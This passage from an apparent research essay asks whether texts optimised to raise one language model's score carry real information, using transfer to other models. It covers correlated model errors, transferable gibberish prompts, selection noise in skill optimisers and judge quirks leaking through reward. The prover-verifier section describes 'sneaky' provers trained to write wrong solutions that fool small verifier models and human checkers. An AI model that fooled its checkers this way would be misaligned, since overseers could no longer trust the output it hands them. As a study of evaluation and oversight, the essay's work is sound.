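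Now suppose the experimenter confirms before testing the text that B lacks the content, can follow similar texts, has the right tools, and misses half of the questions. The experimenter also uses a large test and sees no sign that the text displaced a better method. An informing text might then fail to help B only 5% of the time. If the other figures stay the same, the ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and the odds of exploitation become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

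The numbers are invented, but they show why the checks on B matter more than B's failure to gain. If B already scores 99%, almost no text can raise its score noticeably, whether the text informs or exploits A. Both probabilities in the ratio are then close to 1, so B's failure to gain is almost no evidence that the text exploits A.

Adding readers helps only if they could fail for different reasons. If a third reader, C, also fails to gain, independently of B, the ratio of 2 applies again and raises the probability of exploitation from 33% to 50%. If C is closely related to B, its failure adds little evidence.

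A more informative panel would include readers with and without the suspected flaw but with similar knowledge. Suppose the experimenter suspects that a text works by putting the right option first. If the text helps readers that tend to choose the first option but not equally knowledgeable readers without that habit, that is much stronger evidence of exploitation than a failure to help one arbitrary second reader. The experimenter could then test the explanation directly by reversing the order of the options for the first group.

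## Why helping many readers does not prove that a text informs

A text that fails to help a second reader may still inform the first. The opposite inference, that a text must inform because it helps many readers, is also invalid. It usually goes like this:

1. The text raised the scores of readers A, B, C, D and E.
2. A gain from exploitation appears only in readers that have the flaw.
3. Different readers are unlikely to have the same flaw.
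4. Therefore, the text informs.

The third premise is the weak one, because it assumes that readers' flaws are independent. Suppose again that 20% of texts like this one work mainly by exploiting A, and that each of these texts has a 20% chance of helping any other given reader. Suppose also that a text that informs A has a 50% chance of helping all four other readers. If flaws are independent, a text that exploits A has only a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance of helping all four, so once a text has helped all four, the probability that it works mainly by exploiting A falls from 20% to 0.08%.

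If the four readers are so alike that either all share A's flaw or none does, an exploiting text helps all four 20% of the time, and the probability of exploitation falls only to 9%. Adding more readers of the same kind would not lower it further.

### One model's explanations in other models

Pal and colleagues shared explanations among five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They took one model's working, without any stated answer, and used it to replace the working of each of the other models, which then only had to answer. The main test used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, each with a patient's notes and a question that requires calculating a clinical value.

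Two models gave the same answer 66% of the time when they shared an explanation, up from 25%. The models' average accuracy never exceeded about 42% in any condition, and two models can't agree on the right answer more often than either of them gives it. They must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer at least about 24% of the time. On a second set of problems, in which models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

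Whether an explanation helped depended on its source. The table shows each reader's gain in percentage points on the medical problems, compared with answering without any working:

| Source (its own accuracy) | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B (14%) | | −3 | −21 | −6 | −4 | −8.5 |
| OpenThinker-7B (24%) | +11 | | −19 | −10 | −13 | −7.8 |
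| GPT-OSS-20B (43%) | +16 | +26 | | +4 | +6 | +13.0 |
| QwQ-32B (38%) | +24 | +19 | −6 | | −1 | +9.0 |
| DAPO-32B (41%) | +21 | +22 | −6 | +4 | | +10.3 |

Explanations from the two weakest models lowered the average accuracy of the others. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% without any explanation and 24% with Nemotron's. Each score comes from only 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

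Deleting the stated answers mattered most for Nemotron, the smallest model. It scored 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's full explanations but 26% with the answers removed, so part of its gain from the full text came from copying.

Pal and colleagues also tried to write explanations that depended less on any one model. Several models each proposed a next sentence, and another model chose the one it found least surprising. This method raised agreement more than the others, but the readers' average accuracy was about 39%, the same as with GPT-OSS-20B's explanations alone.

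Three of the panel's five models have "Qwen", the name of Alibaba's model family, in their full names, so some of the panel's agreement may reflect a common origin.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated explanations produced in four ways. Explanations that led models to agree more tended to get higher ratings, and the ratings were more closely related to agreement than to accuracy. But this pattern rests on only four kinds of explanation, and Pal and colleagues advise caution. The participants rated the explanations for clarity and did not use them to solve problems, because many lacked the medical knowledge. They rated the steps in GPT-OSS-20B's explanations 1.16 points less clear on a five-point scale than those in DAPO-32B's, although GPT-OSS-20B's explanations helped other models at least as much.

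A final experiment trained two further models on the medical problems with reinforcement learning and gave their explanations to the original five:

| Source model | Source's own accuracy | Readers' agreement | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 11% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 46% | 25% → 44% |

Agreement rose in both cases, but only Llama's explanations made the readers more accurate. A developer who judged the DeepSeek model's explanations by agreement would have seen a large improvement, even though the explanations helped readers no more than before.

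### Why models have the same flaws

Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, so a misconception common on the web can end up in all of them. Most also have similar architectures. They process text from left to right, for instance, which is a likely reason why repeating the prompt helped so many of them. Developers sometimes train one model on another's answers, a practice called *distillation*, which can copy mistakes as well as knowledge. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, can add another shared bias if companies reward the same style of answer.

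*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. When two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

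On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these links. Some models may also be linked in ways that aren't public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no stated connection between them.

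Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked as making the same mistake.

### How often models fail together

Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models' errors was about 0.6 on three of four datasets and 0.37 on the fourth, meaning that the models tended to overestimate the same items and underestimate the same items.

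Even complete agreement can be misleading. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers differed from the majority view of 100 people. If judges with the same individual accuracy had made independent errors, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

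Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models missed 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. Chen also proved that groups with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their models fail. A panel's effective number of independent readers uses only the average correlation, so it can make unanimous success look more convincing than it is.

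Choosing models from different families is a common remedy, but it may help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

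Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26 they both accept 8.2%. Lowering the correlation by more than a quarter therefore reduces the false claims they both accept by only 1.6 percentage points.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively, using a method that reads a model's judgement from its internal activity. The actual rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the activity, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

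These studies show that the fact that models have different names and makers does not justify assuming their flaws are independent. However, the studies measure mistakes that models make on their own, not how they respond to a helpful or misleading text.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A pattern can be informative even if people can't make sense of it, so human understanding can't replace independence as a test of whether a pattern is informative or a quirk. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the patterns behind many adversarial examples for image classifiers predict the right label in ordinary photographs, although people cannot recognise them.

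Ilyas and colleagues proposed that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others because they have all learned the same predictive but fragile pattern, so changing that pattern misleads them all. To test this, they trained five kinds of network on images altered to fool an earlier classifier, labelling each image with the class that the alteration was meant to produce. The networks that learned the most about ordinary photographs from these images were of the kinds most often fooled by the earlier classifier's adversarial examples.

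The same pattern can therefore help a classifier find the right label for an ordinary photograph and mislead it into choosing a wrong label for an altered one. Both effects transfer to other classifiers, so transfer alone doesn't show whether a pattern is informing or misleading them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some of the fragile, seemingly unintelligible patterns are entangled with features that people recognise, and argued that they may be easier to interpret than altered images suggest.

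### Gibberish prompts that transfer

Language models also respond to text that looks meaningless. Melamed and McCabe started with ordinary prompts and searched for garbled strings that made the model Vicuna produce similar output. They tried 100 of these strings on other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75% of the responses from Gemini Pro, 62% of its own and 36% of those from Claude 3 Haiku.

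Some of the strings are only partly unreadable. One that replaced a request for two ways to aerate soil still contained "aerate soil", along with "ways" run into other letters. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a finding by Rakotonirina and colleagues that the most transferable machine-made prompts contain more English words and depend less on word order than those that don't transfer. The ordinary meaning of the words may therefore explain part of the transfer.

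The garbled strings of Duan and colleagues also carried enough content for models to solve some mathematics problems, which takes more than picking out keywords. On simple problems, five models not used in the search averaged 54% with the garbled text, 88% with the original and 27% with the shuffled control. The strings had lost some information or made it harder to use, but they held much more than the shuffled text.

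Other strange prompts seem to help without saying anything about the task. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted words from ordinary prompts and kept the versions that scored best. One became "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". With it, InstructGPT's accuracy on arithmetic problems was 86.7%, compared with 81.5% for the grammatical version. They found that such pruning helps many models. Many models are therefore sensitive to wording, but this does not mean that a prompt pruned for one model will help another.

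Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts with no apparent connection to the task. They had a model write prompts about tone, ritual or character, and rejected any that used words from a list of task-related terms. With the best of these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts optimised with knowledge of the task. On one set of science questions, strings of mostly meaningless text did about as well as the readable prompts. But all these prompts told the model to answer directly or in a fixed form, which may account for part of their effect.

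Batorski and colleagues conclude that the prompts mostly transfer poorly between models. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with a prompt found for OLMo-3-7B and 53.2% with one found for Qwen itself. The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is weaker, because it scored 36.5% with OLMo's prompt and only 38.7% with its own. OLMo scored 89.7% with its own prompt, but most of the gap between OLMo and Llama could reflect a difference in ability.

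These experiments support no general rule about whether gibberish that helps one model will help others. Some of it does because it still has readable content, and some helps mainly the model targeted by the search that produced it. If a prompt with no content did help many models, the most likely explanation would be that they are sensitive to wording in the same way.

### Persuasion without new data

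People can share a flaw too, and a text can exploit it without stating anything false. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who has no new data and instead proposes an interpretation of data that everyone already has. In their theory, people find an interpretation more convincing the better it explains the data, even if the persuader designed it after seeing the data.

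Suppose a skilled fund manager beats the market in 75% of years and an unskilled one in 25%, and half of all managers are skilled. One manager lost to the market for three years and then beat it for three. If skill doesn't change, both kinds of manager are equally likely to produce this record, so the chance that this one is skilled remains 50%.

A salesperson now says that the manager adopted a new strategy after the third year, so the old results are irrelevant to the new one. Under the first interpretation, a record like this had a 0.66% chance of occurring. Under the salesperson's, it had a 4.8% chance, because three losses in a row and three wins in a row are easier to explain separately. An investor who prefers the interpretation that fits better judges only the last three years and believes there is a 96% probability that the manager is skilled.

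If the strategy never changed, half of the managers with this record are skilled. The investor's average log loss on the question of skill has risen from 1 bit to 2.43. Schwartzstein and Sunderam split such an effect into two parts:

- The *information component* is the benefit of moving from the receiver's original interpretation to the true one.
- The *framing component* is the further benefit, or harm, of moving from the true interpretation to the persuader's.

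The investor already had the true interpretation, so the information component is zero and the framing component is −1.43 bits.

All investors who judge interpretations by their fit would make the same mistake and believe the story, so adding more of them to the panel would not reveal the problem. Telling them the true interpretation would not reveal it either, because they already know that interpretation and reject it for fitting less well.

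Such a story can move people only so far. By Bayes' rule, a belief after seeing the data can't exceed the original belief divided by the probability of the data under the interpretation. If the data are 90% likely under an interpretation, a belief that started at 50% can't rise above 56%. Competing persuaders tend to offer interpretations that fit the data so well that the data hardly change anyone's mind, so they don't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. A persuader facing several people also does better with private messages suited to each of them, so some of the effect of persuasion depends on the particular reader.

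### What transfer does show

When a text helps readers that were not used to choose or optimise it, its benefit is less likely to come from lucky selection or quirks of the original reader. Part of the gain must also be shared across the population those readers represent. But the text could still be false, because a misleading explanation can affect all those readers in the same way.

Transfer also proves less when the score is agreement, popularity or another model's approval, because a false text can do well on these with every reader. The experimenter therefore has to compare the readers' answers with the truth, using an answer key, a calculation or later events. In the fund example, the manager's results over the next several years would be a better test than asking more investors.

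Accuracy is a stronger score, but a text can raise accuracy without informing readers, as the effect of separators on exam scores illustrates. The experimenter still needs a counterfactual test to find out whether the content helped readers.

A check for contradictions can expose some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, that 61 is above 72, they are consistent and agree with each other, so the check misses their shared error.

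## What happens to the transferable share as a text is optimised harder against one reader

Transfer tests usually start with a finished text, but the result can depend on how hard someone searched for that text. A developer can use a first draft, or try a thousand versions on one reader and keep the top scorer. The longer search usually finds a text that scores higher with that reader, and some of the gain may come from content that any reader could use, some from a closer fit to that reader's quirks, and some from luck. The amount of search or training aimed at one reader's score is called the *optimisation pressure* on the text.

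### Keeping the best of many candidates

Suppose a writer produces *n* independent candidate texts, measures each one on the same reader and keeps the one with the highest gain. For each candidate:

measured gain = shared part + reader-specific part + noise

The shared part is what other readers would gain on average. Suppose also that the three parts are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of zero, so that gains are relative to the average candidate. If V is variance, then:

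V(measured gain) = V(shared) + V(specific) + V(noise)

A candidate with a high measured gain probably has a high shared part, a high reader-specific part and good luck. With normal distributions, the expected size of each part is proportional to its variance. For a candidate with measured gain *m*:

expected shared part = *m* × V(shared) ÷ V(measured gain)

The same formula gives the other two parts. It also applies to the winner, because the writer picked it by its measured gain alone. Trying more candidates raises *m* but changes none of the variances, so the expected proportions don't depend on *n*.

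For example, let the standard deviations be 3 points for the shared part, 2 for the reader-specific part and 1 for the noise. The variances are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so the measured gain has a standard deviation of 3.74. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a measured gain of 9.4 points. Of this, 9/14 is shared, 4/14 is reader-specific and 1/14 is noise. The table shows the rounded averages for three sizes of search:

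| Candidates | Measured gain of the winner | Shared | Reader-specific | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Measuring the winner of the 100 candidates again would remove the noise from its score and give an average benefit of 8.7 points for the original reader. The transferable share is therefore 6.0/8.7, or 69%. A developer who divides by the winning score of 9.4 instead would get 64%, which understates the share.

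The constant share of 69% applies only to the points that selection adds. If the average candidate already gives every reader 5 points, the shared part of the total gain is 100% for a single candidate, 84% for the best of 10, 80% for the best of 100 and 79% for the best of 1,000. It falls because the points from selection, which are only 69% shared, make up more of the total as the number of candidates grows.

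### When luck is most of the gain

The noise in the example is small. Skill optimisers often score a revision from one run on 30 tasks or fewer, so the noise can be much larger than any real improvement. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 1, the highest-scoring of eight candidates has an average measured gain of 12.5 points, of which 10.4 are noise.

In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the gain that selection alone can produce. They ran three skill optimisers on computer-terminal, customer-service and business tasks, with two models as readers. Each optimiser started from the same hand-written skill, had a model revise it, and kept revisions that scored better on a small set of tasks. Two of the 18 runs returned the original skill, leaving 16 learned skills.

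The researchers then simulated each optimiser with candidates that were exact copies of the original skill. They estimated how often that skill solved each development task, drew random results for as many copies as the optimiser had tried candidates, and applied the optimiser's own rule for keeping a candidate. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the reader, the reported gains from two of the optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, were 3 to 17 points. Choosing among identical copies produced gains at least as large in 56% to 94% of simulations. On separate test tasks, the average success rate of the 16 learned skills was only 0.1 points higher than the original's, with a 95% upper bound of 1.6 points.

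Much of the apparent gain came from a starting score that was low by chance. Each of these GEPA and SkillOpt runs compared its candidates with the lowest of the original skill's two or three development scores. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a typical starting score instead, copies reached the gains reported for customer service only 2% to 17% of the time. Even so, the two skills with those gains changed test success by only −0.9 and +2.7 points.

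The third optimiser, which *SkillAdam* (2026) introduced, shows another way for luck to accumulate. Its original form runs the current skill on a small batch of tasks, uses the results to write a revision, and scores the revision on the same batch. Suppose the current skill solves each of ten tasks half the time but happens to solve only three. If the revision were an exact copy, it would on average solve five and look two tasks better. If the current skill happens to solve seven, the copy usually looks worse and the optimiser rejects it. The optimiser keeps only apparent improvements, so good and bad luck don't cancel out.

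The learned skills' only lasting effect was to make the models read about 16% more input. When GPT-6-Luna used the three customer-service skills developed with DeepSeek, it read 8% to 38% more than with the original skill, and its success rate was 3.6 to 6.2 points lower. A transferable share would mean little here because the skills produced no clear gain on DeepSeek.

A second measurement removes much of this luck. In the simulations, a rule that accepted any higher score from one run accepted 24% to 41% of exact copies. A rule that also required the candidate to win on a second run accepted 6% to 17% of them, and it still accepted 55% to 94% of revisions that really solved two more tasks.

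### Other comparisons of validation and test gains

Selection does not always produce an empty gain. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two models and two kinds of task. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several passages, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems. The table shows the gains in points on the validation tasks used for selection and on 500 or 250 new test tasks:

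| Model and task | Optimiser | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
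| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

GEPA's validation score also includes credit for correct format and completed calls, so its two columns are on different scales. The zeros mean GEPA returned the original prompt.

On MATH-500, both optimisers gained 6.0 validation points with DeepSeek, but only GEPA's gain held up. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that noise alone would give the best of *k* candidates on *n* tasks as roughly:

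gain from noise ≈ (σ ÷ √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

Here σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. SkillOpt tried 20 candidates on 50 tasks, for which the formula gives 8.3 points, more than the 6 it gained. GEPA tried three on 100 tasks, for which the formula gives 3.4. The formula overstates the effect for small *k*. In the researchers' simulations of pure noise, the median best gain was 6.2 points for SkillOpt's run and 1.9 for GEPA's. SkillOpt's gain was therefore about what chance alone would produce, while GEPA's was above 4.9 points, the 95th percentile in its simulations.

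Some of the losses have a clear cause. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt's one accepted revision for DeepSeek told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers. This made the answers longer, and the scoring rule penalises extra words.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller average loss. Across 17 revised prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Of the 12 prompts that did better on validation, nine also did better on the test and three did worse. Results varied widely. On hearsay evidence questions, validation gains of 12 and 20 points became changes of −2 and +2 on the test, while one prompt for protecting private information gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on the test. Most of these sets had fewer than 50 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. The optimiser also received feedback on the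 validation questions after its first revision, so some of the validation gains could come from adapting to those questions, as well as from lucky selection.

All three comparisons use the same reader for selection and testing. Testing on new tasks removes the part of the gain that came from luck or from fitting the old tasks, but not the part specific to that reader. Measuring how much of the remaining gain transfers to other readers requires testing the text on them.

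### What lowers the share and what raises it

Under the normal model, the transferable share stays constant because both real parts can grow without limit. But a task may need only a few missing facts. Suppose one fact adds 6 points for every reader and half of the candidates state it, while the reader-specific part and the noise still have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best of 100 candidates almost certainly states the fact, and its reader-specific part averages 4.0 points, so the transferable share is 60%. With 10,000 candidates, the reader-specific part grows to 6.6 points and the share falls to 48%. Other readers still gain 6 points, so the extra search helps only the original reader.

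Zhou and colleagues found signs of such a ceiling when they replaced the hand-written skill with the words "Solve the task." and ran GEPA and SkillOpt again with GPT-6-Luna. On business tasks, test success rose from 25.0% to 44.4% with GEPA and 43.3% with SkillOpt. Both optimisers had reached about the same level when they started from the hand-written skill, which scored 37.2% before optimisation. Each successful skill was a single rewrite of the three words, and no further rewrite scored higher on the development tasks. These scores all come from one reader, so they show a limit on the gain but not how much of it would carry over to other readers.

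The transferable share can fall faster if the reader-specific part has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviations are again 3, 2 and 1, but one candidate in 200 also contains a string that raises this reader's score by 15 points and does nothing for others. A search of 10 candidates has a 5% chance of including such a string. A search of 1,000 will typically include about five, and one of them will almost certainly score highest. With exactly five, the highest scorer's shared part averages 2.8 points, compared with 7.8 without such strings. The transferable share drops to 15%, and other readers gain less than from the best of 10 ordinary candidates.

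The choice of separator between worked examples changed GPT-4o's exam score by more than 45 points, and the best separator differed between models. A search over a few hundred formats could easily find an extreme case that a search over ten would miss.

The share can also rise during a search if the optimiser fixes one reader's format problems first. Suppose the first revision gains 10 points by correcting an output error that other readers never make, and each of the next five adds advice that gains every reader 2 points. The share is zero after the first revision and 50% after the sixth. It could then fall once only that one reader's quirks are left to exploit.

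Readers differ in how much they can gain from format advice. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, every model received a list of the legal moves and had to return one in a fixed format. With the basic prompt, Muse Spark 1.2 gave illegal or unreadable answers 9.0% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 4.9% and Qwen3.8 27B 0.6%. Jev 1.13 can only choose from the list, so it never made this mistake.

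There is less evidence that format comes first, but it did in GEPA's search on MATH-500 with DeepSeek. The first successful revision added instructions to output only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals. The next added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about the subject. The format rules suit the grading program, so they would also help any other reader that breaks them. How widely a format fix is shared therefore depends on how many other readers have the same problem.

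### Large gains and poor transfer in chess

The chess study shows that a large gain for one model can come with poor transfer. Flash Lite responded most to optimisation. The best of six optimisers raised its score from 26.3% to 33.9% on average over three runs, while no optimiser raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna. But Flash Lite's prompt made most of the other models worse.

Jev's prompt helped every other model. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any of the six optimisers achieved on average when working with DeepSeek itself (16.3%). One possible reason is that Jev cannot make format mistakes, so none of its gain could come from correcting them. The study did not test this explanation.

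Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its score in a single run on the test puzzles. Six optimisers, run three times each, gave them up to 18 prompts to choose from. If all 18 were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would score 1.8 points above average by luck. The choice can exaggerate gains on other models too, because they were all tested on the same 559 puzzles, which a prompt may happen to suit. This bias cannot explain why 16 of the 49 pairings got worse.

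The results compare finished prompts from different models, so they do not show how transfer changes as one prompt is optimised further. Flash Lite's prompt might have transferred badly from the start.

### Scoring candidates on several readers

A writer can reduce the reader-specific part by measuring each candidate on several readers and keeping the one with the best average gain. If the readers' quirks and noise are independent, averaging over four readers divides the variance of each by four. In the example with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1, the best of 100 candidates now gives a new reader 7.0 points instead of 6.0, and the transferable share rises from 69% to 90%.

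Testing each candidate on four readers takes four times as many measurements. With only 100 measurements in total, the writer could test 100 candidates on one reader or 25 on four. New readers would gain 6.0 points from the first search and 5.5 from the second, so the second would be slightly worse for them even though a larger share of its measured gain transfers. The result reverses when the reader-specific part varies more. If its standard deviation is 6 points, new readers gain 3.3 points from the search on one reader and 4.1 from the search on four. Testing on related readers would help less, because their quirks would not average out.

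An early experiment supports this approach. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) studied machine-made prompts for getting facts out of language models. The prompts beat hand-written ones on the model used to find them but did worse on another model. Prompts found by using a mix of models during the search worked well across models.

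In the more recent *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks and developed skills from records of models attempting them. In tests across models, skills based on several models' attempts scored 73.1%, while skills based on one model's attempts scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. More attempts could help by themselves, so the gain can be attributed to mixing models only if the mixed and single-model collections were equally large. Weaker models' attempts produced more transferable skills than stronger models' attempts.

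Belikova and colleagues also tested five systems for improving skills from narrow or varied experience, all with the same model as the reader. On average, skills from narrow experience raised scores by 3.6 points on the training tasks but lowered them by 0.2 on test tasks. Skills from varied experience raised scores by 1.3 points in training and 4.9 on the test. However, one system gained 18.0 test points from varied experience, while the other four averaged only 1.6. Varied experience seems to reduce overfitting to tasks, but less reliably than the five-system average suggests.

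### Restricting the search to readable text

A model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Some optimisers adjust these numbers directly instead of searching over words, so the result need not correspond to any word. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, studied 4,800 embeddings optimised this way for 40 visual concepts, such as a particular dog. They used three models, which generate, detect and classify images.

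To move an embedding from one model to another, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models' embeddings for more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fitting almost always worked nearly as well after the move, but the optimised embeddings lost much of their effect. The models therefore represented ordinary words in compatible ways, but the optimisation found solutions specific to one model.

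An optimised embedding could stay closer to "strawberry" than to any other word and still make the image generator draw a sombrero. Embeddings that started near unrelated words worked as well as those that started near the right one. Trabucco and colleagues compare these embeddings to adversarial attacks, because small changes override what the model would normally do with the nearby word.

These results suggest that requiring readable text helps, since it rules out many solutions that only one model can use. But the ordinary words did not come from a search, so the experiment doesn't compare two searches that differ only in whether the output must be readable. Moving an embedding also changed both the model and the task. Readable text can still be specific to one reader, like the spreadsheet skills that kept Qwen-3.5-4B's commands to one line.

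### Rewarding what two judges share

When a model's judgement provides the reward in training, the judge's quirks can affect what the trained model learns. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was usually a copy of the student given a favourite animal, and it scored each list by how probable it found the list. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to write lists the judge scored highly.

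Kim and Choi compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 versions of the experiment, the students' preferences diverged in the same direction as their judges', by a statistically significant amount. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by less than 10%. When the judge came from a different model family, no version showed a significant effect.

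The researchers then split the reward into two parts by scoring every list with both judges:

shared part = (score from own judge + score from other judge) ÷ 2

differing part = (score from own judge − score from other judge) ÷ 2

The score from the student's own judge is the sum of the two parts. If that judge gives a list 8 and the other gives it 6, the shared part is 7 and the differing part is 1. Kim and Choi trained students on the shared part alone in two versions of the experiment, and the difference between the students' preferences disappeared in both. The students still changed as much overall and followed the rules for the lists as well as before. The differing part had accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

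Averaging two judges' rewards is a limited remedy, because the average still contains half of each judge's quirks. Both students in a pair received the same reward, so the reward could not pull them towards different animals, but a student could still have picked up some of both preferences. The experiment shows that the preference was passed on through the part of the reward on which the judges differed, but not that averaging removes the judges' quirks. In the best-of-*n* model, averaging over two readers halves the variance of the reader-specific part but does not reduce any flaw they share.

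### Following transfer during training

*Prover-verifier training* uses a weaker reader to make a model's solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution is correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that fool it. The verifiers became harder to fool as training went on.

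Kirchner and colleagues also asked people with limited time to check the solutions. As the provers trained against a changing verifier, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. Both effects therefore transferred from small models to people.

Later systems, such as SkillOS and EASE, reward a writer directly for a reader's success. Their transfer results compare finished writers, and so do the before-and-after tests of explanations from models trained on medical problems.

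No published study seems to plot the transferable share of a text against the number of optimisation steps or candidates. Kirchner and colleagues come closest, but they measured how well people could judge solutions, not how much a text improved another reader's work. Zhou and colleagues tested the successive skills that two optimisers kept for customer-service tasks, using the same reader throughout. From the first kept skill onwards, the development gain rose by 6.7 points, while the test gain stayed within 2.7 points of its starting value. In signalling games, co-adaptation loss on new objects rises over training, but this too was measured with the original listener.

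The missing experiment would optimise a text against one reader and save the best version after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The original reader and several readers from different families, named in advance, would then use each saved text on new tasks. Comparing the original reader's gains with the others' would give the transferable share at each point. In some searches, every candidate should be an exact copy of the starting text, to measure what selection produces by itself. Other searches could score candidates on several readers or allow unreadable text, to test the remedies under the same optimisation pressure.

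Each search would need several runs, because the differences could be small. Suppose the original reader gains 10 points throughout, while the other readers' average gain falls from 7 to 5. If a text changes the outcome on a fifth of 1,000 tasks, one reader's gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a single search with one other reader could easily miss this 2-point fall. With enough searches and readers, a flat transferable share would fit the normal model, a steady decline would suggest a ceiling on shared content or a heavy tail of quirks, and an early rise would suggest that the optimiser was fixing the original reader's format first.

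## When a gain should carry over to a new reader

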